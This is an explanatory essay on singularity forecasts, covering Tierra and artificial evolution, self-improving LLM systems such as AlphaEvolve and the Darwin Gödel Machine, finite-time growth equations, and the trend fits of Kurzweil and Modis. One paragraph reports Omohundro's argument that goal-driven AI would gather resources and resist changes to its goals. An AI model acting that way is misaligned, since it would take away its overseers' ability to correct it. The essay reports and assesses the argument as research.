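Both of their inputs were too low. The fastest supercomputer of June 2013 was more than 500,000 times as fast as the CM-5, far more than a thousandfold gain in twenty years, although part of the gain came from building bigger machines. Neuroscientists now estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Most estimates of the brain's computing power that account for these connections fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision, near the middle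 of that range.

The forecast of 2025 was quite good, even though the arithmetic behind it was not. Farmer and Belin had explained that this could happen because, with exponential growth, an estimate of the brain's computing capacity that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only twenty years.

Farmer and Belin expected software to be the tighter limit. Small random changes broke conventional programs, whereas organisms tolerate many mutations. Artificial life would need programs that could learn, pursue goals in poorly defined surroundings and write other programs. They did not know whether this would take a few broad breakthroughs or a long series of specialised discoveries. If a few breakthroughs were enough, they expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century. Language models can now write programs and learn from examples, which meets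 some of these requirements. No one has yet made robust artificial organisms that live and evolve without human help, but the forecast date is still decades away.

### Hillis, Casti and Omohundro

Danny Hillis, whose company Thinking Machines built the CM-5, also expected evolution to produce what engineers could not. He used an earlier machine to evolve sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list of numbers. The best human design for sixteen numbers needed 60 comparisons, and Hillis's evolved networks got stuck at 65. He then let the test lists evolve too, rewarding those the networks failed to sort, and the best network improved to 61. In an interview for John Brockman's book *The Third Culture* (1995), he compared the present with the time when single cells were turning into multicellular organisms, and expected a change of that size within his lifetime.

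John Casti, a mathematician who had worked at the Santa Fe Institute, was among the prominent technologists *IEEE Spectrum* surveyed for its 2008 special report on the Singularity. He called the idea sound and thought the Singularity would happen within about seventy years. He expected machines to become a new dominant species that would mostly ignore people, as people ignore ants, but he gave no model of how machines would reach that point.

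Steve Omohundro is a less clear case. He helped to found a centre for complex systems research at the University of Illinois and later argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost any AI with goals would have reason to improve itself, since a more capable version would achieve those goals better. It would also have reason to gather resources and to resist changes to its goals. His argument gives a self-improving machine a motive, which von Neumann's design lacked, but does not establish how much or how fast the machine could improve.

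### Tierra

Farmer and Belin had written that the central problem in artificial life was probably how to make self-copying patterns robust enough to evolve into more and more complex ones. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, tried to solve it with a system called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he explained that he wanted to skip the origin of life and imitate the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution in which dozens of major animal groups appeared.

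He wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and he put it into a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Its descendants competed for memory and for time on the processor. A routine called the reaper deleted programs when the memory was about 80% full, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random errors changed about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and the computer occasionally flipped other bits.

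Ordinary machine code is brittle, so Ray invented a virtual computer with a more forgiving language of only 32 instructions. A program could reach another piece of code by searching nearby for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address. The virtual computer also kept the programs contained, since they could not run on a real machine without it.

The first parasites needed only one mutation. The original program measured its own length by looking for a pattern that marked its end. If a flipped bit produced the same pattern halfway through, the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. The offspring lacked the copying routine. But programs could run a neighbour's code, though not overwrite it, so a parasite near an intact program used that program's routine to copy itself.

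An arms race followed, in which hosts of 79 instructions resisted the parasites and parasites of 51 instructions got round the resistance. Other hosts became "hyper-parasites", which took over a parasite's processor to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. Some hyper-parasites then shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to help them reproduce. Cheats of 27 instructions later settled between them and took control. Ray had programmed none of these strategies. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest creature needed 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original.

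The changes did not keep building up in the same way. In the runs Ray studied most closely, he allocated processor time so that it favoured neither large nor small creatures. Creatures of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of computing. Then, within one or two million more, creatures of roughly 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. Different sizes rose and fell within that range, but Ray never saw much larger creatures take over in runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions. When he favoured large creatures, their size usually levelled off in the upper hundreds. In one such run it climbed past 23,000 instructions with no sign of stopping, though a longer program is not necessarily more capable.

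Ray described Tierra as showing open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms, but his runs were too short to establish this. Replacing a memory full of the original creatures once took about 300,000 instructions, so the longest run covered roughly 9,000 generations. He admitted that the results fell far short of the Cambrian explosion. A sceptic needed a way to tell whether evolution in a system like Tierra had stalled.

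### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a measure in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (1992). They argued that counting new genes would be misleading because most are useless, and that counting old ones would include a great deal of genetic junk. They decided to count genes that were new and that organisms went on using. In their first model, simulated bugs lost food each time they moved. A gene that kept making them move had to bring in enough food to make up for the loss, or selection would remove it.

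Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, simplified the measure so that it would work for almost any evolving system. They chose a kind of component, such as a genotype or a family of animals, and gave each one a counter that rises by one for every unit of time it survives. Three quantities follow:

- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
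- *Mean activity* is the average reading of their counters.
- *New activity* is the contribution of components that have only just survived long enough to suggest that they are useful.

Multiplying diversity by mean activity gives the total adaptation in the system. The three ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation to find out how much of this total was due to chance. The shadow had the same number of births, deaths and mutations, but the creatures that reproduced and died were picked at random. Only activity above the shadow's level counted as adaptation.

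| Evolution | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | bounded | zero | zero | every neutral shadow |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo, at some settings |
| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo was John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. At its most active settings it kept producing useful new genotypes, but they replaced old ones and diversity stopped growing. Diversity in two fossil data sets, by contrast, rose over the long run despite several mass extinctions. One data set covered 7,111 families and the other 3,358 families of sea animals. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time had unbounded evolution.

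The comparison has weaknesses. It compares genotypes in Echo with families in the fossil record, and part of the rise in fossil diversity could be an illusion, since recent rocks supply more fossils than old ones. The definition of "unbounded" also requires diversity to grow at least in proportion to time, so a system whose diversity grew forever in proportion to the square root of time would count as bounded.

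Passing the test was less impressive than the three had hoped. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that eventually passed, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that the measure leaves out something important. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon reported that a world called Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass, after systems like Tierra had failed. In Geb, simulated creatures with evolving neural networks moved around a grid of 400 squares, mating and killing. Channon then looked for faults in the test, changed how it corrects for chance, and found that Geb still passed. But Geb was clearly not the beginning of an intelligence explosion. The test detects a continuing supply of useful novelty, which a system can have without becoming any better at designing things.

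### What the plateau implied for self-improving software

Tierra's creatures met most of von Neumann's conditions. They copied themselves and passed on mutations, and some descendants were more elaborate than their ancestors, yet no explosion followed. Crossing his threshold is evidently not enough, although Tierra also made it easy to cross. Von Neumann had warned that choosing parts that are too large and capable avoids the problem instead of solving it. Ray's creatures needed only 80 parts because the virtual computer carried out each instruction for them.

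Evolution in Tierra also offered few rewards for complexity. A creature did well by copying itself, defending itself or exploiting its neighbours, and short programs could do all of this. In 2003 other researchers got self-copying programs to evolve difficult logical operations, but they had to provide the incentive themselves. They rewarded the programs for nine increasingly complex functions, as *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* points out, and gave no reward for inventing others.

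Farmer and Belin could fairly have replied that Tierra tested the wrong mechanism, since its mutations were random and they expected organisms to redesign themselves on purpose. A deliberate designer would find improvements with far fewer failures. But even a brilliant designer needs a way to tell whether a new version is better, and if the available tests stop rewarding improvement, a faster designer only reaches the plateau sooner. In a small example of this, Hillis's sorting networks improved again once he gave them harder tests.

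The plateau is therefore good evidence against a runaway in a closed world with a simple goal. It is much weaker evidence against one in an AI that works on science or engineering, where there are an enormous number of problems and real-world tests often show whether a solution works.

### Evolution with language models

Since about 2022 researchers have replaced blind mutation with language models. The usual method keeps a collection of scored programs. A language model reads a promising program, often with earlier attempts and their results, and proposes a change. An automatic test scores the new version, and the better versions join the collection. This is close to the Lamarckian process that Farmer and Belin described, because what the system learned from earlier versions directly shapes the next.

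Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way. It runs on Gemini, a family of language models, and it made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve had slightly improved the process that produces its own successor, but engineers had chosen the routine and supplied the test.

The same month, a team including the digital-evolution researcher Jeff Clune introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant built around a language model. It goes further by editing its own code. Over 80 rounds of changes, its success rate on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the system improved by making better use of it.

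Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, draw on von Neumann to explain why such loops have not run away. They argue that self-improving AI may also have a threshold, above which a system could recover an adequate description of itself, simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes. They find no evidence that current language models can do this completely, and they classify almost all existing systems as improving within a fixed framework, where returns diminish.

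They also point to model collapse, a modern version of von Neumann's degeneration. When developers train each generation of models on text from the previous one, rare patterns tend to disappear and the output becomes less varied. Developers can counter this with an outside check, such as keeping only generated code that passes its tests.

The threshold is still a hypothesis. A computer can copy a language model's files perfectly without any introspection, so von Neumann's original condition for self-reproduction is easy to meet. People also improved their tools for thousands of years without an adequate description of their own brains. Some of the evidence that self-improvement quickly levels off comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 on much weaker models. Zhang and colleagues make a better-supported point when they observe that even the most sophisticated systems, including the Darwin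 Gödel Machine, depend on external benchmarks and human-written criteria.

Some researchers are trying to reduce that dependence. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the programs that evaluate each new version evolve alongside the versions they evaluate. Hillis had done the same with sorting networks, but a computer could easily check whether a list was in order. It is much harder to check whether an evolving evaluator of general ability still rewards the right things.

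## Growth equations that reach infinity at a finite date

Evolution in Tierra levelled off, but the world's population and economy had been growing ever faster for thousands of years. From 1960 on, several researchers fitted equations to that record, and some of their curves reached infinity within the lifetimes of people then alive. Mathematicians call this a *finite-time singularity*. Nothing on a finite planet can become infinite, so any such curve must stop fitting before that date. Most of the researchers who fitted such curves took the date as a deadline by which growth would have to change fundamentally.

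### The equation

Suppose that a quantity x grows according to the equation

dx/dt = a·x^(1+δ)

Its growth rate, meaning its growth per year as a share of its size, is then a·x^δ. If δ is zero, the growth rate is always a. This is ordinary exponential growth, x = x₀·e^(at), which becomes very large but is finite at every date. If δ is above zero, the growth rate rises as x rises. Solving the equation gives

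1/x^δ = 1/x₀^δ − δ·a·t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at

t = 1/(δ·a·x₀^δ)

The left-hand side can be zero only if x is infinite, so x becomes infinite at that date.

The initial growth rate is a·x₀^δ, so with δ = 1 and an initial rate of 2% a year, the quantity reaches infinity after 1/0.02 = 50 years. It doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25 and so on, and these intervals add up to 50 years. At a constant 2%, it would double every 35 years and would be only 2.7 times its original size after 50. Yudkowsky's four-year series of computer doublings follows the same pattern.

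Any δ above zero produces the infinity, but the size of δ strongly affects the date. With δ = 0.1, the same initial growth rate puts the date 500 years away.

### World population and 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois published the most famous of these curves in the journal *Science* in 1960. When fruit flies fill a bottle, they compete for food and their growth slows. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three engineers reasoned that a larger population might be better at supporting itself. They let the growth rate rise with the population and fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

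population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This corresponds to a δ of about 1. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls it surprisingly accurate. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

That Friday has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The margin of error extends to 2032, but the population fell below the predicted curve long ago.

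| Middle of the year | The 1960 curve | World population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

For about three decades the population was above the curve. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, but the population's lead over the curve had halved since 1974. The growth rate had peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and had been falling for about twenty years. It is now below 1%, and since 1974 the world has added a billion people roughly every twelve years, which is closer to linear than exponential growth.

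Population growth slowed as people in most countries became richer and better educated, gained access to contraception, and had fewer children, not because of famine or crowding. The average family moved towards little more than two children, the number von Foerster's group had wanted governments to maintain. Higher productivity no longer made the population grow faster, so the feedback behind the equation broke.

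The fit had also made the date look more certain than it was, because the margin of five and a half years held only if the equation was right. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, points out that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

### Population and stock prices

Forty years later, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried again with more data. They had used similar equations to study cracking materials and stock market crashes. Their paper *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) examined world population, world economic output and six stock indices. The longest stock record was for the Dow Jones index of large American companies, which other researchers had extended back to 1790.

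The derivation starts with the logistic equation, in which growth stops when a population reaches a ceiling set by its resources. Technology can raise the ceiling, and a larger population may produce more technology. If the ceiling rises faster than the population, it never stops growth, and the logistic equation turns into one whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date. A ceiling at any one time therefore doesn't rule out runaway growth if growth itself keeps raising the ceiling.

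The simple curves they fitted reached infinity in 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P, another American index. They then added waves that shorten as the date approaches, which cut the typical error for population to about a quarter of its previous size and moved its date to 2056. To test how stable that date was, they made eight versions of the population data by dropping points from the beginning or the end or adding a recent one. Seven gave similar dates, which they summarised as 2052 ± 10.

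Only the version that ended in 1970 gave a noticeably different answer, so anyone who had tried the method before population growth slowed would have got a different answer too. The waves also give the curve seven adjustable parameters in total, and with so few data points, a closer fit is weak evidence that the waves are real.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They compared this to a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it wobbles faster and faster, and in theory would wobble infinitely often in a finite time, but friction stops it just before. On this view, the slowdown meant that humanity was already entering the transition. The comparison is reasonable physics, but it makes the theory hard to test with population figures, because both faster and slower growth would support it.

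Their forecasts for the Dow are easier to check. They expected it to rise from about 11,000 at the start of 2000 to 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned that the curve would become unreliable closer to the singularity. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 at about 48,000. It had grown by about 6% a year since 2000, but reaching 100,000 required about 9%. The early forecast was only a few years off, but the index did not accelerate towards 100,000 as they had predicted.

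### Cities that must innovate ever faster

The Santa Fe Institute's best-known work on such equations concerns cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, among them the institute's physicist Geoffrey West, compared cities of different sizes in the United States, China and Europe. They fitted the equation

Y = Y₀·N^β

where N is a city's population and Y is a total such as its wages or the length of its cables. If β is above 1, larger cities have more of Y per person, and if it is below 1, they have less.

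| Quantity | Country | β | A city with twice the people has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private research jobs | US | 1.34 | 2.5 times as many |
| New patents | US | 1.27 | 2.4 times as many |
| Serious crimes | US | 1.16 | 2.2 times as many |
| Total wages | US | 1.12 | 2.2 times as much |
| Housing | US | 1.00 | twice as much |
| Road surface | Germany | 0.83 | 1.8 times as much |
| Petrol stations | US | 0.77 | 1.7 times as many |

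Larger cities need less infrastructure per person, roughly as larger animals use less energy per kilogram and live at a slower pace. But wages, inventions and crime per person rise with city size, and people walk about 6% faster with each doubling of the population.

To get from these exponents to growth over time, Bettencourt and colleagues supposed that a city spends its resources on two things. It costs R a year to maintain each inhabitant and E to add a new one, so

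dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

In the model, a city eventually stops growing if β is below 1 and grows exponentially if β is exactly 1. If β is above 1, and the city is large enough for its resources to exceed what it needs for maintenance, its population becomes infinite at a finite date. For a city of a million people, the estimated date is roughly fifty years away.

West and his co-authors argued that resources would run out before growth reached infinity. Growth would then stall and the city would collapse, unless a major innovation changed the terms of the equation and started a new cycle. A city that is larger at the start of a cycle has less time before it needs the next innovation, because the interval is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). A growing city therefore needs major innovations at an ever faster rate, which they called an "accelerating treadmill". They thought the same was very likely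 true of companies, and they cited Kurzweil's waves of technological change in support.

Good treats faster invention as a result of greater intelligence, whereas West treats it as a condition for survival. Nothing in West's equation ensures that the innovations will arrive in time.

The treadmill also speeds up only gradually. With β = 1.15, a city has to grow about a hundredfold before the interval between innovations halves. The paper's fitted curve for the history of New York has β = 1.09, which would require growth of about 2,200-fold. The equation also holds the cost of each inhabitant constant, although the paper reports that costs such as housing rise with city size about as fast as wealth does. If the costs of maintaining and adding people both rose this way, they would cancel the advantage of size, and the city would grow exponentially without a singularity.

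### Testing the urban exponents

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician with a post at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that the data showed a power law. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), he reanalysed the economic output of 366 American metropolitan areas. The power law accounts for 96% of the variation in total output, but mainly because more people produce more in total. Even if output per person were unrelated to city size, the figure would be 94%. For output per person, the power law accounts for only 24% of the variation, compared with 23% for a logarithmic curve and 26% for a logistic curve, on which output per person levels off in large cities.

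These curves look almost the same over the range of real cities, but only the power law produces a singularity in the growth equation. Growth keeps accelerating under the logarithmic curve but never becomes infinite, and under the logistic curve it settles into an ordinary exponential. The evidence for the singularity therefore depends on a difference that the data were too noisy to show.

Another explanation Shalizi offered for the higher output of large cities is that they attract specialists, such as surgeons and financial firms, who need many customers. In the 133 areas with complete data, city size made no further difference once he had accounted for four specialist industries.

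Another problem is that the exponents come from comparing many cities at one date, while the growth equation describes one city over time. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, studied wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. Across cities in 2006 the exponent was 1.13, but within individual cities it averaged between 4 and 5. One therefore cannot infer a city's history from a comparison between cities. The larger exponent does not mean that size has an enormous effect, since wages also rise over the years in cities whose population hardly changes.

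*Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports the same kind of mismatch in 275 Chinese cities. Results from Brazil are more favorable to West. In *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (2019), Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues followed 5,507 municipalities and found that each had its own exponent. The average came close to the exponent across cities, but only after the researchers removed outside influences and excluded slow-growing municipalities.

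A universal law also looks less likely than it did in 2007. *Scalable Analysis of Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) covers 21,280 cities worldwide and concludes that a single exponent may not apply to all of them. The growth equation also implies that big cities keep outgrowing small ones, which conflicts with the main finding of *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (2025). Larger cities do tend to be somewhat more productive per person, at least in the United States, but this is a much weaker claim than a finite-time singularity.

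### What a resistive term does

In Hanson's 1998 discussion of the Singularity, Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objected that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that there is always such a term. He was thinking of breakdowns, power failures and the hostility of people left behind. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took, and that some apparent barriers might turn out to be misconceptions.

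Mathematically, Benford's claim needs a condition, because a resistive term removes the infinity only if it eventually becomes as large as the term driving the growth. The equation for cities already contains a resistive term, the resources needed to maintain the inhabitants, and it still reaches infinity. Those needs grow in proportion to N, while the resources available grow in proportion to N^β, so above a certain size the gap between them keeps widening.

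The earlier example, with δ = 1 and a rate of 2%, can be given such a term:

dx/dt = 0.02·x²·(1 − x/K)

Growth now stops at the ceiling K. Starting from x = 1, the results are as follows.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 10 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | infinite | 28 | 2.1 |
| 55 | – | 100 | 2.2 |

With a ceiling of 3, growth never exceeds 1.5% a year. With a ceiling of 100, it reaches 50% a year, and x rises from 10 to 99 in about eight years. People living through those years would probably call them a singularity. Benford's objection therefore works against growth to infinity, which Vinge had never claimed, but not against a burst of rapid growth. To rule that out, he would have needed to show that the ceiling was close.

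A low ceiling is hard to recognise in advance because all three columns begin in much the same way. Adding the ceiling afterwards, as *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* does for von Foerster's equation, can give a reasonable fit to a population that has already slowed down.

In the same discussion, the transhumanist Alexander Chislenko suggested that people might keep finding such curves because observers naturally pay most attention to "the parameters that are just about to peak", the hottest trends of the moment. He said they had looked first at population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to an explosion in that one quantity. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

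Von Foerster's article fits this description well, since it appeared within a few years of the peak in population growth. Computing fits it badly, because memory and speed went on improving enormously after Chislenko predicted that people would soon lose interest in them, and computing power is still central to the argument 28 years later. Vinge had accepted the general point but replied that computing was a special case, because powerful computers might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. If they did, those computers could change other trends in a way that a growing population of energy users could not.

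### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson interpreted the same accelerating history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. He used 54 estimates of world economic output over the last two million years. Most came from the economist Brad DeLong, who had derived the early ones from population estimates. Hanson's preferred model has three successive exponential modes.

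| Mode | Output doubles every | Largest part of the economy from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favors the model because it has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple curve like von Foerster's has only three. The prehistoric figures are also little more than informed guesses.

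On this model, growth never becomes infinite, but its rate could jump again. Farming economies had grown more than a hundred times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies more than a hundred times as fast as farming ones. If the next jump were similar in size, output would double about every two weeks. Within six years of becoming noticeable, the new mode of growth would enlarge the economy by a greater factor than the previous two million years had. Hanson knew this sounded fantastic, but he argued that accurate forecasts of farming and industry would have sounded just as fantastic to the people before them.

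Hanson was less sure of the timing. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to the Extropians' list, he suggested that the change might come within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the revised paper, one method dated the change to 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another to 2067, 2075 or 2120. Two of these dates had already passed, and all six rest on two or three earlier transitions.

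Hanson tested the method by pretending that it was 1900. A simpler version of the model, the sum of four exponentials, would have forecast 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version would have forecast only 22-fold growth. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and the preferred version forecast that growth would gradually speed up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. But the economy has instead grown by roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

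The slowdown is also a problem for smooth acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. This is possible, but it doesn't help to choose between the two accounts. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the short, very fast period since the Industrial Revolution could be either the latest part of a continuous acceleration or a new mode. The difference matters for forecasting because a continuous curve gives a date, while a sequence of modes requires a new way of growing that may be impossible to identify beforehand.

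### Replacing people with machines

AI that does the work of people is the most promising candidate for a new way of growing. Johansen and Sornette describe a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer that explains why the old acceleration might have happened and why it stopped. Each person has some chance of producing a useful idea, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. For most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive at the same low standard of living. The population's growth rate was therefore proportional to its size, which is the equation with δ = 1. Once people used the gains to live better instead of having more children, this feedback loop ended.

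AI could close this feedback loop again, because an economy can manufacture more computers in a way it cannot manufacture more people. If computers can do almost any job, extra output can pay for more of them to serve as workers and researchers, which raises output further. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth under this assumption.

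Johansen and Sornette had already worked out the condition for a runaway with a fixed human population. If the rate of discovery depends on existing knowledge raised to one power and on capital, such as machines, raised to another, a finite-time singularity occurs when the two exponents add up to more than 1. Two exponents of 0.6 would be enough, although neither would produce a singularity alone, so considering each feedback separately makes a runaway look harder to reach than it is.

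Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts follow trivially from "knife-edge" conditions. When output depends only on things the economy can accumulate, an exponent slightly below 1 leads to diminishing returns and finite growth, while an exponent slightly above 1 sends output to infinity. The paper is right that the forecasts depend mostly on their assumptions. But if the exponent is 1.2, small errors in measuring it would not change the result. The knife-edge case is an exponent of exactly 1, which gives steady exponential growth. An exponent just below 1 could also allow a very long period of fast growth before diminishing returns took hold.

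World output has not accelerated in this way, even though AI has advanced very quickly in 2025 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against these models, because they describe an economy in which machines can replace nearly all human labour, and people still do most of the world's work.

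## Exponentials, S-curves and physical limits in technology trends

Growth in world output has not sped up, but computers have improved far faster than the economy has grown for more than a century. Ray Kurzweil based the best-known forecast of the Singularity on that record. Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for businesses, studied much of the same evidence and concluded that change was about to slow down.

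### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, compared 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000, so growth was faster than exponential.

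Kurzweil explained this with two feedback loops. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and people spend more on computers as they become more useful. In his model, V is computing speed per dollar. It is proportional to what engineers know, and knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing people do. If spending is constant, then

dV/dt = k·V

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially at a rate g, then

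dV/dt = k·e^(gt)·V

and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil called this a *double exponential*. (The formula at the end of his derivation simplifies to an exponential of t², which accelerates more gently, but the equations do give a double exponential.) The model assumes that the same amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge.

The curve he fitted to the machines was

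calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023. He used "the Singularity" to mean a period of growth so steep that it would look vertical to people living through it, although the curve never becomes infinite. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he dated it to 2045.

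Kurzweil thought each technology's growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, at which point a new technology takes over. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If each new technology can improve a thousandfold and a successor arrives every twenty years, the overall trend doubles about every two years even though each technology levels off. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits taking over.

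Processor clock speeds are a good example of one source of improvement levelling off and another taking over. They rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, to 3.8 billion cycles per second, and have not doubled since. Chips kept getting faster because designers made them do more calculations at once.

But four past handovers from one computing technology to the next do not guarantee a fifth. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had objected that trends die out, giving the example that dinosaurs did not keep getting bigger. Kurzweil's *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing always helps its users. Kurzweil also recalled biochemists who had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and thought the rest would take centuries. If their output doubled every year, they would finish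 in a little over thirteen years. His answer gives a reason to expect that people will keep looking for a successor to the current technology, but not that they will find one in time.

### Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil also argued that progress in general was accelerating, and the graphs of historical milestones at the start of his 2005 book used data from Modis. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complained that Kurzweil had not checked the data. One set of milestones consisted of Modis's own guesses, and Kurzweil had counted the average of thirteen other sets as a further independent source.

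Modis had collected 302 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped them into 28. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The amount of change is therefore inversely proportional to the time until the next milestone. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted an exponential and an S-curve to these values. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. The S-curve put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146, with the fastest change in the mid-1990s.

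The rate of change did not become infinite. The obvious candidate for the next milestone is modern AI. If it dates from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it came thirteen years after the date given by the exponential fit and about ten years before the date given by the S-curve. Neither fit deserves much trust, however, because choosing the milestones is a matter of judgment. Someone had told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list, and he raised the possibility that milestones cluster near the present only because people remember recent events better.

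His more general argument was that every exponential in nature is the early part of a logistic curve. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow, which gives

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, and α is the initial growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)). When the quantity has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the curve by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the curve's value. The last column below assumes a quantity that initially doubles every two years.

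| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential too high by | Ceiling compared with today | Years to midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 times | 13 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 times | 8.5 |
| 13% | 15% | 8 times | 5.5 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 times | 3 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 times | 0 |

If measurements are off by 10%, an S-curve can't be distinguished from an exponential until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. In practice it takes longer, because people fit whichever exponential comes closest to the data, and this hides some of the bend. For American oil production, Modis found that the exponential and S-curve fits separated only at about 20% of the ceiling.

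The ceiling is also very hard to estimate from early data. Modis's fit to twentieth-century world population levelled off at about 9 billion. His fit to population since the time of Christ levelled off at 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times higher, and he warned that this figure could be wrong by up to 75%.

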